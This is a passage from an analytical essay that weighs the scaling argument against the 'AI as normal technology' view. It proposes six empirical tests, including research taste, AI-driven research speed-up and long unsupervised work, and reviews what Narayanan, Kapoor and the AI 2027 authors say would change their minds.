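A quicker method is to show models only older papers and ask which ones later became influential. This measures whether a model can predict other scientists' taste, which it could do well without ever proposing a question that surprised them. Zvi said in October 2026 that AIs are good at "the type of research taste we can measure". Once developers can measure an aspect of taste, they can train for it, so success on these tests doesn't show whether models also have the aspects nobody has learned to measure. Still, critics who respond to every success by pointing to an unmeasured aspect are no longer making predictions that a test could check.

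### Does AI speed up research by more than the money does?

Companies have sharply increased their spending on AI research while also giving their researchers better AI agents, and either change could speed up progress. Suppose a company triples its research spending and its models then improve twice as fast. If progress grows with the square root of spending, the extra money accounts for a factor of 1.73 and AI for only a further 1.15. If progress grows with spending to the power 0.3, those factors are 1.39 and 1.44. Nobody knows the right exponent, which is one reason METR could attribute most of Anthropic's acceleration to AI while two economists found that spending and other inputs appear to explain much of it.

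An experiment would avoid this guesswork. A company could randomly assign half of its research projects to the newest agents and half to agents from a year earlier, give both groups equal computing budgets, and compare their progress after three months. Ideas would leak between the teams, and the company would have commercial reasons to keep the result secret. Outside evaluators with access to the company could help make it public.

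The size of the speed-up matters as much as the cause. The joint statement says that automating part of AI research leaves another part as the bottleneck, so before strong AGI research will accelerate "but not dramatically so". Both groups could have expected roughly a doubling. A commenter on the statement asked what would follow if AI did 60 to 70% of the research work while people still supplied the ideas. If AI did 70% instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go 1 / 0.3, or about 3.3, times as fast. A speed-up well beyond that, with spending held constant, would mean AI had taken over much of the remaining work too. People who make the scaling argument expect this eventually, and people who raise the gap objection do not.

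### The six tests together

| Test | Expected if the scaling argument is right | Expected if the gap objection is right | What could spoil it | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judgement compared with checkable tasks | Odds of success rise at similar rates | Judgement falls further behind | Models trained to please graders; lack of practice environments | Judgement is weak, and nobody has measured its rate of improvement |
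| New concepts from old knowledge | Larger models trained on old text write original programs, and later find new theories | They never get past small changes to examples | Leaked modern text; too little old text | Simple programs only |
| Learning a job over months | An experienced agent pulls ahead of a fresh copy | It stays level with the fresh copy | Model upgrades; people tidying its notes | Agents save useful notes when told what to save |
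| Long unsupervised work | Rare disasters become steadily rarer | The rate of disasters stops falling | Selected tasks; unnoticed errors | Roughly even odds on tasks of a few hours |
| Choosing research problems | Models' projects approach the value of experts' projects | They stay well behind | Years of delay; judges' own tastes | Mostly anecdotes |
| Faster research at equal spending | A speed-up beyond about three times | A speed-up that levels off at about three times or less | Spending, secrecy, one-time jumps | About a doubling at one company, with the cause in dispute |

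### What would change their minds?

Narayanan and Kapoor say in the joint statement that if companies develop and deploy strong AGI within the next decade, their normal-technology view "has failed and/or is no longer useful". The two groups use "strong AGI" to mean systems that learn, adapt and work on their own at least as well as top humans. The condition is clear, but the dispute would be over by the time anyone could observe it.

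They also acknowledge that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, which would be an earlier warning sign. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) told a machine-learning conference in July that the framework holds "unless and until" there is such a discontinuity. He also argued that no milestone a company reaches in the lab will suddenly put everyone out of work.

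According to a participant in a forum discussion, *is ai as normal technology a misnomer*, Narayanan said he would change his view significantly if a fairly general-purpose personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. This condition is more useful because it has a date and people could see for themselves whether it was met. Agents that still fail at much ordinary office work probably don't meet it, though people could disagree about what counts as "fairly general-purpose".

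Narayanan and Kapoor's central thesis is harder to test. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) holds that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when companies develop it, and that many limits on AI lie outside the systems themselves. They describe this as a very weak claim, and they warned readers not to adopt it out of disappointment with GPT-5. The warning is consistent with their thesis, but by the same reasoning impressive models do little to refute it. Of the six tests, long unsupervised work and faster research bear on the thesis most directly.

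In the joint statement, Daniel Kokotajlo and two of his "AI 2027" co-authors gave median dates for strong AGI of 2030, 2033 and 2035, and the group has since moved its forecasts earlier. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the claims that progress has strict speed limits and that people will adopt advanced AI slowly. The group would have most reason to reconsider if AI took over most AI research and progress still did not speed up much. Among the critics, Gary Marcus made his view testable with a 2022 bet on five tasks, but only one or two of them concern the abilities now in dispute.

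The joint statement came out of a two-day workshop in July 2025, where participants from both groups looked for strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find almost none. Both groups expected AI to remain a normal technology until strong AGI arrives, and thought the world in early 2029 would probably look much as it did in 2025. The two views therefore predict nearly the same things for the years in which most of the evidence will come in.

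At least one of the shared predictions already looks wrong. Both groups predicted in the statement that in early 2029 AIs "will not be able to independently discover new science". In October 2026 Anthropic's model found, without human input, the core of an algorithm that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, though one could object that mathematics is not science or that the question was already famous. The prediction's failure doesn't favour either group, but it suggests that both underestimated the pace of progress on checkable problems.

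The two groups said they were still working together on metrics that could distinguish between their predicted futures before either arrives. Whichever metrics they choose, each side would have to write down its probabilities for the results beforehand, and nobody has published any for most of the six tests.
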